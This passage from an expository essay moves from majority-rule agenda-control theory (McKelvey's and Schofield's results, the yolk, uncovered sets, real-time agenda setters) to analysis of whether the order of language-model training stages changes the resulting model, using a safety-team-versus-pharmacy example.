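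The proof uses the mirror trick repeatedly. From any policy, at least one reflection leads further from the middle of the electorate, so the setter can keep moving policy outwards for as long as she likes. Once the current policy is extreme enough, a majority will vote to replace it with her real target, however unattractive that target is.

The theorem also holds when preferences aren't measured by straight-line distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) requires only that each voter's utility be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any point to almost any other, even if every voter likes the destination less than some other available policy. The top cycle, which the last section used to identify the options that could win, therefore covers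 virtually the whole space.

Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, works with smooth preferences and counts how many dimensions the trouble needs. With an odd number of voters, two dimensions are enough for almost every set of preferences to leave no unbeaten policy. With three dimensions, cycles run arbitrarily close to every policy, and the space divides into a finite number of regions within which majority votes can link any two points. With four or more there is only one such region. An even number of voters raises each of these figures by one. (Jeffrey Banks later found errors in some of Schofield's proofs and corrected them.)

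People often confuse McKelvey's theorem with Schofield's earlier theorem from 1978. Miller points out that the two differ on whether policy can jump. McKelvey's setter has to make policy jump, as in the table, where each proposal lands on the far side of a line through two members' ideals. If policy has to move continuously, the majority behind a move disappears when policy reaches that line. In two dimensions, policy therefore stays essentially within the area where no change would please everyone, which for the council is the triangle between the three ideals.

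Requiring more than a bare majority also protects against agenda control. In two dimensions, an unbeaten policy always exists if a change needs more than two-thirds of the votes, and a much smaller margin is often enough. In one of Miller's examples, 435 voters are scattered over a plane, and an unbeaten policy exists once a change needs 230 votes, against 218 for a simple majority. The protection weakens with more issues, since the threshold that guarantees an unbeaten policy rises to three-quarters in three dimensions and keeps rising after that. McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* shows that if a change needs q votes out of n, the number of dimensions needed for instability is at most 2q − n + 1. For 67 votes out of 100, that is at most 35 dimensions.

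### The yolk

McKelvey's theorem shows that a route exists, but not how long it is. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) answer that question using a circle called the *yolk*.

A median line is one with no more than half the voters on either side. When an unbeaten policy exists, every median line passes through it. Otherwise the lines don't all meet at one point, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches them all. Its centre marks the middle of the electorate, and its radius r measures how far the voters are from the perfect balance that Plott's condition requires. The council's yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of ideals, with its centre at about (3, 1.7) and a radius of about 1.7.

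Any policy beats every policy that lies more than 2r further from the centre, so one vote can move policy outwards by at most 2r, and k votes by at most 2kr. For the council, 2r is about 3.4. The four policies in the table lie 0.3, 3.6, 6.0 and 8.9 from the centre, so each step stays within the limit. Two votes could have reached no further than 7.1, so the setter needed at least three to reach the policy at 8.9.

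A larger yolk gives the setter more power. (The article's abstract calls the feasibility of agenda control "inversely related" to the yolk's size, but its propositions and conclusion establish the opposite.) If the radius is zero, she can't move policy outwards at all. Feld and colleagues show that her power grows gradually with the imbalance among voters, although McKelvey's theorem seems to imply that the slightest imbalance makes it unlimited. When the yolk is tiny, moving policy far outwards takes a great many votes, and moving it at close to the maximum speed requires increasingly large swings from one side of the space to the other. Whatever the yolk's size, two votes are enough to reach any policy closer to the centre than the current one.

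A ban on large changes slows movement away from the centre even more. Feld and colleagues consider a yolk of radius 1 and a ban on proposals more than 6 from the current policy. When the current policy is 2 from the centre, the setter can still increase that distance by the full 2 in one vote. At a distance of 10 she can increase it by at most 0.58, and at 30 by only 0.2. Most winning proposals that lead far outwards are on the opposite side of the space, and the ban rules them out.

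How well these limits protect voters depends on how big yolks are in practice. Feld and colleagues expected them to be small compared with the spread of voters, and later simulations mostly support this. Miller reports that when voters' ideals are drawn at random, the expected radius with several hundred voters is about a quarter of what it is for most small groups, and that it keeps shrinking as voters are added, at roughly the same rate as sampling error. But the yolk is much larger when voters are polarised. With 218 voters in one cluster and 217 in another, much like recent voting patterns in the US House of Representatives, it sits against the inner edge of the bigger cluster, and if one voter changes sides, it moves to the inner edge of the other. Very small groups, like the council, also tend to have large yolks, so the limits protect them least.

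The setter also needs voters who act on very small differences. A and B each gained only 0.06 from the first proposal in the table. If they had required a larger gain before voting for a change, she would have had to offer them more and could not have moved the outcome as far.

### Announced agendas and the uncovered set

If the setter has to announce all her proposals beforehand, voters can look ahead. Suppose she announces the table's sequence. The last vote puts (8.6, 8.6) against whichever policy has survived, and (8.6, 8.6) would beat only (−3, 1.7). Choosing (−3, 1.7) in the second vote therefore leads to (8.6, 8.6), which a majority likes less than either of the earlier policies. Voters can see that (−3, 1.7) will fail, so the first vote is a final choice between (3, 2) and (3, −1.9). A and B choose (3, −1.9), which then survives the remaining votes.

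Shepsle and Barry Weingast found the general limit in 1984. One policy *covers* another if it beats the other and also beats everything the other beats. With sophisticated voters and an amendment agenda fixed in advance, the setter can't get any policy that the status quo covers. The starting point (3, 2) covers (8.6, 8.6) because every member prefers it. Feld and colleagues express the limit as a distance. The outcome can lie at most 4r further from the yolk's centre than the status quo does, however long the agenda is. For the council, the outcome can be at most 7.1 from the centre, so (8.6, 8.6) is out of reach at 8.9.

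Shepsle and Weingast themselves thought the constraint on an agenda setter was loose, and expected her to get close to her ideal point in most cases. Feld and colleagues reply that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters, and that the constraint tightens as the yolk shrinks.

Foresight also couldn't get the council's members to (3, 0), which all three prefer to (3, −1.9), because the setter never put it on the list. The *uncovered set*, the policies that nothing in the whole space covers, excludes such wasteful outcomes. It lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, and Miller's computer study of many groups of voters found that its edge is usually about 2r to 2.5r from the centre. Theorists have shown that electoral competition leads into this set, and so do agendas that anyone can add proposals to, but a setter with a monopoly on proposals can keep the outcome outside it.

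An even simpler rule, normally followed in British and American parliamentary procedure, restrains the setter more by putting the status quo in the last vote. To pass, a policy then has to beat the status quo directly, whether or not voters look ahead, and (8.6, 8.6) would lose to (3, 2) by three votes to none. The setter can do no better than to offer, on its own, her favourite of the policies that beat the status quo.

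### Dividing the issues

Shepsle's other answer, from 1979, was that real assemblies rarely vote on whole packages. They split decisions into issues, and each issue has a median. In the council, the median for roads is 3 and the median for schools is 0, so separate votes lead to (3, 0). The order of the two votes makes no difference, because a member who judges by straight-line distance prefers the same roads budget whatever the schools budget is. Shepsle called an outcome like this a structure-induced equilibrium. It is stable only because the rules forbid proposals that change both budgets at once. Otherwise, (1, 1) would beat (3, 0) with the votes of A and C.

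However, someone has to define the issues. Suppose the council votes first on total extra spending and then on the difference between roads and schools. The members' preferred totals are 0, 6 and 8 million, with a median of 6 million. Their preferred differences (roads minus schools) are 0, 6 and −2 million, with a median of 0. The council therefore spends an extra 3 million on each, which gives schools 3 million more than under the first division. No one can change the result under either division by reordering the votes, but whoever chooses the division decides whether schools get that 3 million.

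In practice, these structures often give power to particular people. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* lists two that theorists credit with stabilising the US Congress: committees that can veto bills in their own areas, and the Speaker's right to set the agenda. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, add that the people who lose under a stable arrangement have a strong incentive to attack it. The losers can introduce new options, redefine the issues, change the voting rule or move the decision elsewhere, so a structure keeps policy stable only while its members don't challenge the structure itself.

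### A setter who proposes as she goes

Shepsle and Weingast's limit on sophisticated voting assumes that the setter fixes her list beforehand. In Ali and colleagues' model, the setter proposes as she goes, which gives her more flexibility but means she can't commit to making or withholding any later proposal. The model also assumes that the number of rounds is limited and that everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

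Given enough rounds, the agenda setter still gets her favourite policy if the choice is *manipulable*, meaning that for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. She can then keep proposing improvements that a majority will support until she reaches her favourite.

Their simplest example has four policies, which we can call P, Q, R and S. The setter likes P best, then Q, then R, then S, and S is the status quo. There are three voters:

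| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | S | P |
| 3 | R | S | P | Q |

All three prefer S to P. But majorities prefer R to S, Q to R and P to Q, so if the setter proposed R, Q and P in turn, myopic voters would accept each one and end up at P. If she had to announce a fixed agenda to sophisticated voters, she could get no further than Q, because S covers P.

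She now has three rounds and chooses each proposal as she goes. In the last round, she will propose the policy she likes best among those that can pass, which takes S to R, R to Q or Q to P. With two rounds left, the outcome is two steps down the chain, so a status quo of S ends in Q and a status quo of R ends in P. In the first round, she proposes R. The voters can see that accepting it leads to P, and that rejecting it leaves S in place with two rounds to go, which leads to Q. Voters 1 and 3 prefer P to Q, so they accept. Both would rather keep S than end at P or Q, but they know that a majority would vote to move away from S in a later round.

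Ali and colleagues prove that, with finitely many policies and no ties, the setter needs at most one round fewer than the number of policies. They also prove that without manipulability, there is at least one starting point from which she can't get her favourite. Under real-time control, the amendment and successive procedures lead to the same outcome.

Manipulability is common when there are many issues. With Euclidean preferences and three or more dimensions, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points. It holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter wants something far from their ideal points, a case in which a fixed agenda would give her almost nothing. It also holds whenever the group is dividing money, since she can take from one voter and share the proceeds with the rest. In that case, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds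 majority. If a choice isn't manipulable, the setter can often make it so by adding an issue or transfers to the package.

With a single issue the condition normally fails, because no majority will move towards the setter's ideal from the median voter's ideal or from any point between the two. With two issues it fails whenever her ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals. It therefore fails for the council, where her ideal of (8.6, 8.6) is well outside the voters' triangle. If she follows the rule for the setter's best moves, she gets from (3, 2) to roughly (4.7, 4.7) and can go no further, however many rounds she has.

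Even so, A and B both prefer the starting point to (4.7, 4.7). They can't keep it because, in a last round starting from (3, 2), B would join C in accepting a policy near (5.6, 3.6). A likes that policy slightly less than (4.7, 4.7), so A votes with C to pass the setter's plan. A and B could defeat the setter by firmly agreeing to reject everything. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would weaken a setter. This is probably the most important gap in the result, since parties and coalitions exist largely to make such agreements.

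The setter also needs a deadline. Without one, she would always go on from Q to P in the four-policy example. A majority prefers R to P, so voters would refuse to leave R once policy reached it. Ali and colleagues show that a setter with unlimited rounds never does better than one with a single round, and sometimes does worse. She benefits from a known end date even if she invented it.

How well the theorem describes real committees depends on what voters can foresee. The subjects in Eckel and Holt's experiments learned to look ahead only gradually, and members of a group rarely know one another's rankings exactly. These limits don't necessarily protect voters, because the same series of proposals works on both perfectly farsighted and completely myopic voters. Ali and colleagues suspect that whether it works on voters in between depends on how they fall short of full foresight.

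### Influence from outside

If a group's preferences always produced a Condorcet winner, sophisticated voters would choose the same policy under every agenda, so an agenda setter could not change the outcome. Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that special interests can still manipulate such a group in a different way, by pushing it into a decision.

In their model, a committee chooses one policy in each period and learns only how well that policy works. Members' views of a policy therefore change only after the committee has tried it, and their ranking of any two policies depends only on their views of those two. Suppose a lobby wants policy F. Without lobbying, the committee would choose D in the first period and F in the second and third. Should the lobby use its influence to get F chosen in the first period?

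If there is always a Condorcet winner, the lobby can't lose by pushing F early. D was the Condorcet winner at the start, so it still beats every other untried policy, and the second choice has to be D or F. If it is F, the lobby already has its two periods of F. If it is D, the committee has now tried both policies once, knows just what it would have known without the lobby, and chooses F in the third period as before. Without a Condorcet winner, pushing F early can backfire, because some third policy might win the second vote. The committee would then learn different things and might never choose F again.

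Anesi and Yu prove a general version that allows for uncertainty about what the committee will learn and for almost any way of learning. If changing the agenda cannot alter the committee's choices, then raising the chance of a policy in any period never reduces how often the committee is likely to have adopted it by any later date. They conclude that no institution of this kind is immune to both sorts of manipulation.

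The theorem shows only that influence would benefit a lobby in the long run if the lobby already had the means to exert it. It doesn't show how easily a lobby could get those means. A committee with cycles isn't safe from lobbies either, since early pressure can still succeed there, though the lobby runs a risk. The argument also applies only to a group that makes the same choice repeatedly and learns from the results. A council that votes once on its budget has nothing to learn between periods, so a Condorcet winner would protect it from the agenda setter without this particular drawback.

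## When two training updates commute and when they do not

In a committee, order matters because each vote eliminates an option. A training stage usually makes some answers more likely and others less likely without eliminating any, and the next stage starts from the resulting probabilities. Two stages commute if they produce the same model in either order. This holds exactly in one idealised form of preference training, but almost never for ordinary gradient steps.

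### Preference training at its exact optimum

Preference training maximises the average of r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], written here without the prompt x. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the trained model π from the reference model π_ref. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof of which model does best. Let

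π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / c

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log c. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference model cancels and we are left with

β log c − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π, so the best model is π*, which makes the divergence zero. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and rescales the results to add up to one.

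Now let A train first and B second, and let B's stage use A's finished model as its reference. The result is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r_A(y)/β) · exp(r_B(y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before either stage. The factors can be multiplied in any order, so B followed by A gives the same model.

In the painkiller example, suppose the original model gives the referral, the packet answer and the full answer a probability of 1/3 each, and β is 1. The safety team's reward multiplies the referral's weight by 4, and the pharmacy chain's reward multiplies the packet answer's weight by 2. If the safety team goes first, the probabilities become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the pharmacy chain's stage then changes them to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the pharmacy chain goes first, they become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the safety team's stage then changes them to the same 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

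The referral is the most likely answer because the safety team's reward is larger. The developer can still influence the result a lot through the training settings. Halving β in the pharmacy chain's stage squares its factor, from 2 to 4, and makes the packet answer as likely as the referral. Extra turns have a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies *reference resets*, in which the developer replaces the reference model with the current model partway through training. At the exact optimum, each reset allows the same reward's factor to be applied once more. Two rounds for the safety team would raise the referral's probability from 4/7 to 16/19, but this isn't order dependence because the amount of training has changed.

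The result also covers DPO. *FestDPO* (2026) restates the argument that DPO has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove order independence for a wider family of methods that includes DPO. They wanted to work out how much each data source contributes to a model without training on every combination of sources, which is much easier if that contribution doesn't depend on the source's place in the sequence.

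The proof assumes that every stage has a finite optimum and reaches it, and that the data determine the relative scores of all the answers. DPO often fails the first condition. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the referral to the full answer, the loss is lowest at a finite ratio between their probabilities. If all 100 prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so there is no finite optimum. The same happens when a pair of answers appears only once, with a single verdict, as is common in preference datasets.

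Tamine and colleagues therefore also tested the result on real training runs. They divided UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored answers, into nine sources by where the prompts came from. They then trained four language models on three, six or nine of these sources, one after another, using a relative of DPO that does have a finite optimum. For each group of sources, they tried three orders and measured how much the resulting models differed in the log-probability gap between a better and a worse answer. For comparison, they repeated one order with different random seeds. In every case, changing the order made at most twice as much difference as changing the seed.

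This is good evidence that order effects can be small in practice, though a ratio between one and two would still be consistent with a real effect. It is weaker evidence about principals who disagree, such as the safety team and the pharmacy chain, who want different answers to the same prompt. For all nine sources, the preferred answer was the highest-scoring one available, so the sources differed mainly in their prompts.

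### Stages that replace earlier ones

The order of the stages has no effect only if each stage uses the previous stage's output as its reference model. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout, the last stage determines the optimum. When the pharmacy chain goes last, the optimum is the original probabilities times the chain's own factors, or 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whatever the safety team's stage did before. The optimum is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 if the safety team goes last.

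Supervised fine-tuning has no reference model. Its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the examples, regardless of what the model did before. If each principal's examples contain only its favourite answer, the optimal model after the last stage gives only the last principal's favourite. The table shows the probabilities of the referral, the packet answer and the full answer when every stage reaches its exact optimum.

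| Kind of stage | Pharmacy chain last | Safety team last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference training, reference is the previous stage's output | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 |
| Preference training, reference is the original model | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The choice of which copy of the model to use as the reference therefore decides whether the order of two preference stages matters completely or not at all. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent recipes drop the penalty when a program checks the answers. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, and an earlier stage can affect the result only where several answers tie for the top score.

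Real training stages stop well short of these optima, so a later stage usually replaces less of an earlier one than the lower rows of the table suggest. The next section covers how much survives a full later stage. The effect of a few steps is easier to work out exactly.

### Two gradient steps

Suppose the developer takes one gradient step on A's loss and one on B's, both with step size η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients at the starting point θ, and H_A and H_B the *Hessians*, which are tables of second derivatives showing how fast each slope changes as each parameter grows.

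The step on A moves the model to θ − ηg_A. The slopes of B's loss have changed along the way, so B's gradient at the new point is roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A instead of g_B. Taking the step on B from there gives

θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

Swapping the roles of A and B gives

θ_BA ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

Both orders share the term in η, and the difference between them is

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

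with an error that shrinks like η³. Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a *Lie bracket*, and it measures how far the two updates are from commuting. It is zero if the two losses depend on entirely separate parameters, because A's step then leaves B's slopes alone and B's step leaves A's alone. In a language model, most parameters affect most answers, so it is rarely zero.

A model with a single parameter t is enough to check the formula. Let A's loss be (t − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1, and let B's be 3(t + 1)²/2, which is lowest at −1 and three times as steep. Start from t = 0 with η = 0.1. The gradients are −1 for A and 3 for B, and the second derivatives are 1 and 3. A step on A moves t to 0.1, where B's gradient is 3.3, so a step on B then takes t to −0.23. In the other order, t goes to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The difference is −0.06, and the formula gives 0.01 × (3 × (−1)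 − 1 × 3) = −0.06. (The match is exact because the losses are quadratic.)

Each principal does better here by going last. The first step pushes the model away from the other principal's target, where that principal's gradient is steeper, so the second step is larger. This is a small recency effect, but the formula doesn't guarantee one. If B's loss were (t − 2)²/2 instead, both principals would want t to rise from 0. A followed by B would end at 0.29 and B followed by A at 0.28, so both would prefer A to go first. The principals would then have no conflict over the order, and choosing it would only be a matter of finding a good curriculum.

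Returning to the conflicting losses, the gap grows quickly when each stage takes more steps:

| Steps per stage | A, then B | B, then A | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | −0.76 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| To convergence | −1 | 1 | 2 |

While the model stays close to its starting point, taking n steps per stage makes the leading term about n² times as large. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore doesn't reduce the effect. If both stages run to convergence, the last principal gets exactly what it wants. Training in either order misses the minimum of the summed loss at t = −0.5, which training on both losses together would reach.

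### Predicting which order is better

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tests whether the bracket predicts order effects in real language models. Each trial has two sources of training data, A and B, and a target E, which is a third set of data on which the developer wants a low loss. The difference in target loss between the two orders is roughly

η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

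where g_E is the gradient of the target loss. If the result is positive, A followed by B leaves the target loss higher, so B should go first. Sweeney improves the estimate by computing g_E at θ − η(g_A + g_B), the point that both orders share apart from the η² terms. In the one-parameter example, that point is −0.2. With A's own loss as the target, the gradient there is −1.2, and multiplying by −0.06 gives 0.072, which is exactly how much worse A does by going first.

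The full Hessian of a language model would be far too large to store, but the method uses only its product with a vector. In these experiments, computing that product takes about twice as much compute as a gradient. The developer can therefore predict which order will be better before training in either.

To check a prediction, Sweeney trains the model in both orders on the same batches and compares the target losses. The SFT tests use Qwen2.5-1.5B and treat task categories such as summarisation as the sources. The DPO tests use the same model with subsets of UltraFeedback. A longer series trains Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary text from different domains. In every case, Sweeney makes the prediction only once, at the start. The table shows how often the predicted order was the better one, where guessing would be right half the time.

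| Steps per source | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | Llama, plain steps (%) | Llama, AdamW (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 93.0 | – |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3 | 47.7 |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 57.1 |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3 | 46.7 |

With plain gradient steps, the bracket works very well at the start and gradually less well after that, as expected of a formula that describes only the neighbourhood of the starting point. It also captures information that the gradients alone do not contain. In one set of Llama trials, the bracket was right 93.6% of the time, against 77.5% for a simpler rule that puts last the source whose gradient is most closely aligned with the target's. The last column is for AdamW, a standard optimiser for fine-tuning language models, where the predictions are at best barely better than guessing.

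These accuracies concern which order is better, not how much better, and the differences were often tiny. At a step size of 0.001, the choice of order changed Llama-3.2-1B's target loss by an average of 0.0003. Sweeney could detect a difference this small because both orders used identical batches, which removes most of the noise. The results are therefore compatible with those of Tamine and colleagues, who found little difference between orders beyond what a new random seed produces.

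Most of the language-model tests also trained only two blocks of parameters in the final layer, about 1–2% of the model. When Sweeney trained the same kinds of blocks in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 80.9%. The largest model in the study had eight billion parameters. A lower loss on some target text is also only loosely related to how often the model gives each answer, which is what the principals in the painkiller example care about.

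### Ranking many sources

With many sources, as with a long agenda, there are too many possible orders to try them all. Sweeney instead computes a score for every pair of sources, adds up each source's scores against all the others, and sorts the sources by their totals. This borrows from a voting method called the Borda count.

With three sources, Sweeney could train in all six orders and compare the results. Scoring complete orders with the pairwise predictions found the best order in 87.5% of 200 trials, and sorting by totals found it in 79%. For larger sets, Sweeney compared the method's rankings with 500 random orders. With one step per source, its ranking of 85 programming-language sources for a Python code target beat about 99% of the random orders, and its rankings of 56 exam subjects did as well or slightly better. With five steps per source, it beat 86% of random orders of ten programming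 languages and 89–96% of random orders of 30 exam subjects.

Sorting makes sense only if the pairwise preferences are consistent. For a given target, they could form a cycle, in which it is better to put A before B, B before C, and C before A. Sweeney found such cycles in only 1.5% of cases, mostly where the order of some pair made hardly any difference. A developer who wants to choose the order for a fixed target can therefore usually find a good one with little computation. These cycles concern which data should come earlier for a single target, whereas majority cycles concern which outcome a group of voters wants, so we can't infer from Sweeney's result how often the principals' own preferences form cycles.

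### Optimisers with memory

The derivation above assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient, but most developers use optimisers whose steps also depend on earlier gradients. The simplest method is *momentum*, where each step uses a running average of the gradients. Typically, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current gradient.

If the running average of the gradients starts at zero and training takes two steps, the first gradient contributes 0.1 of itself to the first step and 0.09 to the second, or 0.19 in total. The second gradient contributes only 0.1. Putting A first therefore moves the model by about −η(0.19g_A + 0.10g_B), and putting B first moves it by about −η(0.10g_A + 0.19g_B). The results differ by about 0.09η(g_B − g_A). For small η, this is much larger than the difference for plain gradient steps, which is proportional to η². It also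 doesn't involve the Hessian, so it appears even if neither principal's training changes the other's gradient.

With momentum, each principal can instead gain by going first, because its gradient has had longer to act when training stops. Using the same one-parameter losses, starting point and step size as before, the model ends at −0.011 if A goes first and at −0.047 if B goes first.

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, proves this for a general class of optimisers, including AdamW, whose memory depends on the number of steps taken. AdamW keeps a running average of gradients, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been, and corrects both for how recently they started. In a 16-step window partway through an AdamW run, the weight on a gradient falls from 0.815 at the first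 step to 0.100 at the last.

Experiments on Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, match the theory closely. The order effect grew in proportion to η^1.99 with plain steps and η^1.00 with momentum. When Sweeney lengthened momentum's memory as the step size shrank, so that it always covered the same amount of training, the exponent rose back to 1.96. This explains why the bracket predicts so poorly under AdamW, which adds a larger effect that the bracket leaves out. A version of the score that allows for AdamW's memory did only a little better, getting 59.6% correct at ten steps.

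For whole stages, momentum probably matters less than these results suggest. Most gradients eventually get their full weight, and only the last few dozen before training ends fall noticeably short. With the 0.9 rule, the total shortfall is about nine steps' worth of gradients, or about 1% of a 948-step stage, the length of the smaller Apertus model's DPO stage. The effect of one stage on the next stage's gradients has no such limit, as the one-parameter example showed. The 1% estimate also covers only momentum. AdamW's record of gradient sizes typically goes back much further, and developers may or may not clear it between stages.

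More immediately, memory makes order effects hard to measure. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. Each mixture was run 25 times with the examples shuffled differently. At the lowest learning rate, comparing one run of each mixture gave the opposite result to comparing the averages 16.5% of the time. At the highest rate, this rose to 43.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. At the middle rate, Sweeney's formula implies that a reliable comparison would need about 65 runs of each mixture. A developer who trains once with the safety team's stage first and once with it last could easily mistake this noise for an effect of stage order, or miss a real effect.

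Sweeney also uses the theory to explain when the better order of sources can form a cycle. If we treat AdamW's record of gradient sizes as fixed, its first-order effect gives each source a single score, and the better order of any pair depends only on which score is higher, so this effect alone can't produce a cycle. The bracket can produce one because part of it depends on the particular pair. Sweeney calculated the effects for 700 combinations of sources and settings. In 286 of them, the pair-specific part was smaller than the rest for every pair, and none of those contained a cycle, though some of the others did. These cycles are predictions, since Sweeney did not train models to confirm them.

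### What the order leaves in the weights

If two orders lead to different models, someone with access to the models might be able to tell which order produced which. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) tests this with four models of one to eight billion parameters. Two copies of a model each take one plain gradient step on each of two sources, in opposite orders. Sweeney subtracts one copy's parameters from the other's and checks whether the difference points along the bracket or against it. This identified the orders correctly in 66 of 72 pairs (92%), including every pair for the two largest models and 14 of 18 for the smallest.

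To run the test, an investigator needs the original model, both data sources and both finished models. With only one finished model, accuracy fell to chance for three of the four. An outsider who suspects that a developer put one principal's stage last would normally have only that one model, so the method can't yet serve as an audit.

The order effect is also concentrated on a small part of the vocabulary. Sweeney calculates how much each token contributes to the difference in target loss. In the three models with a full set of checks, 0.3–1.5% of the vocabulary accounted for 80% of the total on average. Random changes to the parameters can also produce such concentration, so it proves little by itself. The better evidence is that 82–99% of the top 20 tokens predicted by the bracket were also in the top 20 calculated from the actual difference between the trained models, compared with 35–49%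 for random changes of the same size.

Many of these tokens are easy to connect with the data. For code and legal text, nine of the top 20 were digits, perhaps because numbers mark array positions in code and sections in legal text. In a four-billion-parameter model, giving less weight in training to the ten tokens that contributed most to the gap closed a median of 32% of it. Doing the same to similarly common tokens with scores near zero closed almost none. If the same holds for principals who disagree, the order of training might barely change a model's average scores but still change how it answers particular questions. Nobody has shown this for a case like the painkiller question, where the principals want different answers to the same prompt.

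The trace fades quickly with further training. Sweeney took pairs of models and trained both further on the same third source. In the 18 runs where the difference between the models initially pointed along the bracket, the median share remaining in the original direction was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. The models might still differ in other ways, and in some runs the direction reversed.

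Sweeney is the sole author of all three of these papers, so the measurements rest largely on one person's work. When Sweeney repeated the prediction test for the third paper, with 18 trials per model, two models scored 100% and the third 72%, so accuracy varies from model to model even in very short runs. The formula doesn't depend on Sweeney's work alone, because the bracket is standard mathematics and Rukhovich and colleagues had already used it in 2025 to study the order of training data.

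### Order as a training signal

Most developers shuffle the examples within a stage and treat their order as noise. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that order can carry information. The argument starts from the same expansion, in which batch B's gradient includes the extra term −ηH_B g_A when B follows batch A. These extra terms point in different directions and largely cancel over time if a developer reshuffles the data before every pass, but they can add up if the same order repeats.

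LeDoux tested this with a small two-layer network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, and all the runs used the same pairs and the same starting parameters. Only the order differed:

| Order of examples | Test accuracy (%) | Passes through the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted in strides of 99, same every pass | 99.5 | 487 |
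| Random, same every pass | 99.5 | 659 |
| Reshuffled before every pass | 0.30 | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer, same every pass | 0.01 | 5,000 |

The network trained on reshuffled data memorised the training set without learning the general rule, and the network trained on data sorted by answer did neither. The network trained on data ordered in strides of 99 built its solution around waves with a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. No single example shows the stride, so the network must have picked it up from the order of the examples. The same frequency appeared with all six random seeds that LeDoux tried, although one network stalled at 20–25% accuracy.

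This task is unusually well suited to showing an effect of data order. Solutions to this kind of arithmetic are made of repeating waves, and any fixed order of the numbers contains a repeating pattern that the network can use. With a much smaller divisor and about a quarter of all possible pairs for training, training on reshuffled data also worked, and training in a fixed order was only about 20% faster. LeDoux ran the reshuffled and answer-sorted versions with one seed each.

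LeDoux also estimates that order accounts for 83–89% of the size of the average gradient over a pass, even with reshuffling. LeDoux compares the actual gradient with the average from three reshuffled passes and attributes the remainder to order, so the estimate includes noise that later passes cancel. Sweeney says of these figures that order can make up a large share of each gradient and still have little effect on where training ends.

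The experiment matters for the agenda setter because every ordering used the same examples, so inspecting the training data for bias would not distinguish the successful runs from the failures. But LeDoux's orders took hundreds of repetitions to have an effect, and a developer normally takes a model through its sequence of stages only once.

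## When later training overrides earlier training

A recency effect occurs when whatever came last has more influence. In the extreme case, only the last stage would matter, so training on the safety team's data and then on the pharmacy chain's would give the same model as training on the pharmacy chain's data alone. The one-parameter example in the previous section behaved this way once each stage ran to convergence. If language models did too, an agenda setter would only have to put the favoured principal last.

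This rule is easy to test because it predicts particular numbers. A researcher can train one copy of a model on A then B and another on B alone, and check whether the two copies match.

### Two objectives in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran the experiment with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model. They trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, here about 1% of its size. Each stage used the model it started from as its reference model. For each of four pairs of objectives, they trained in both orders and tested both objectives after every stage.

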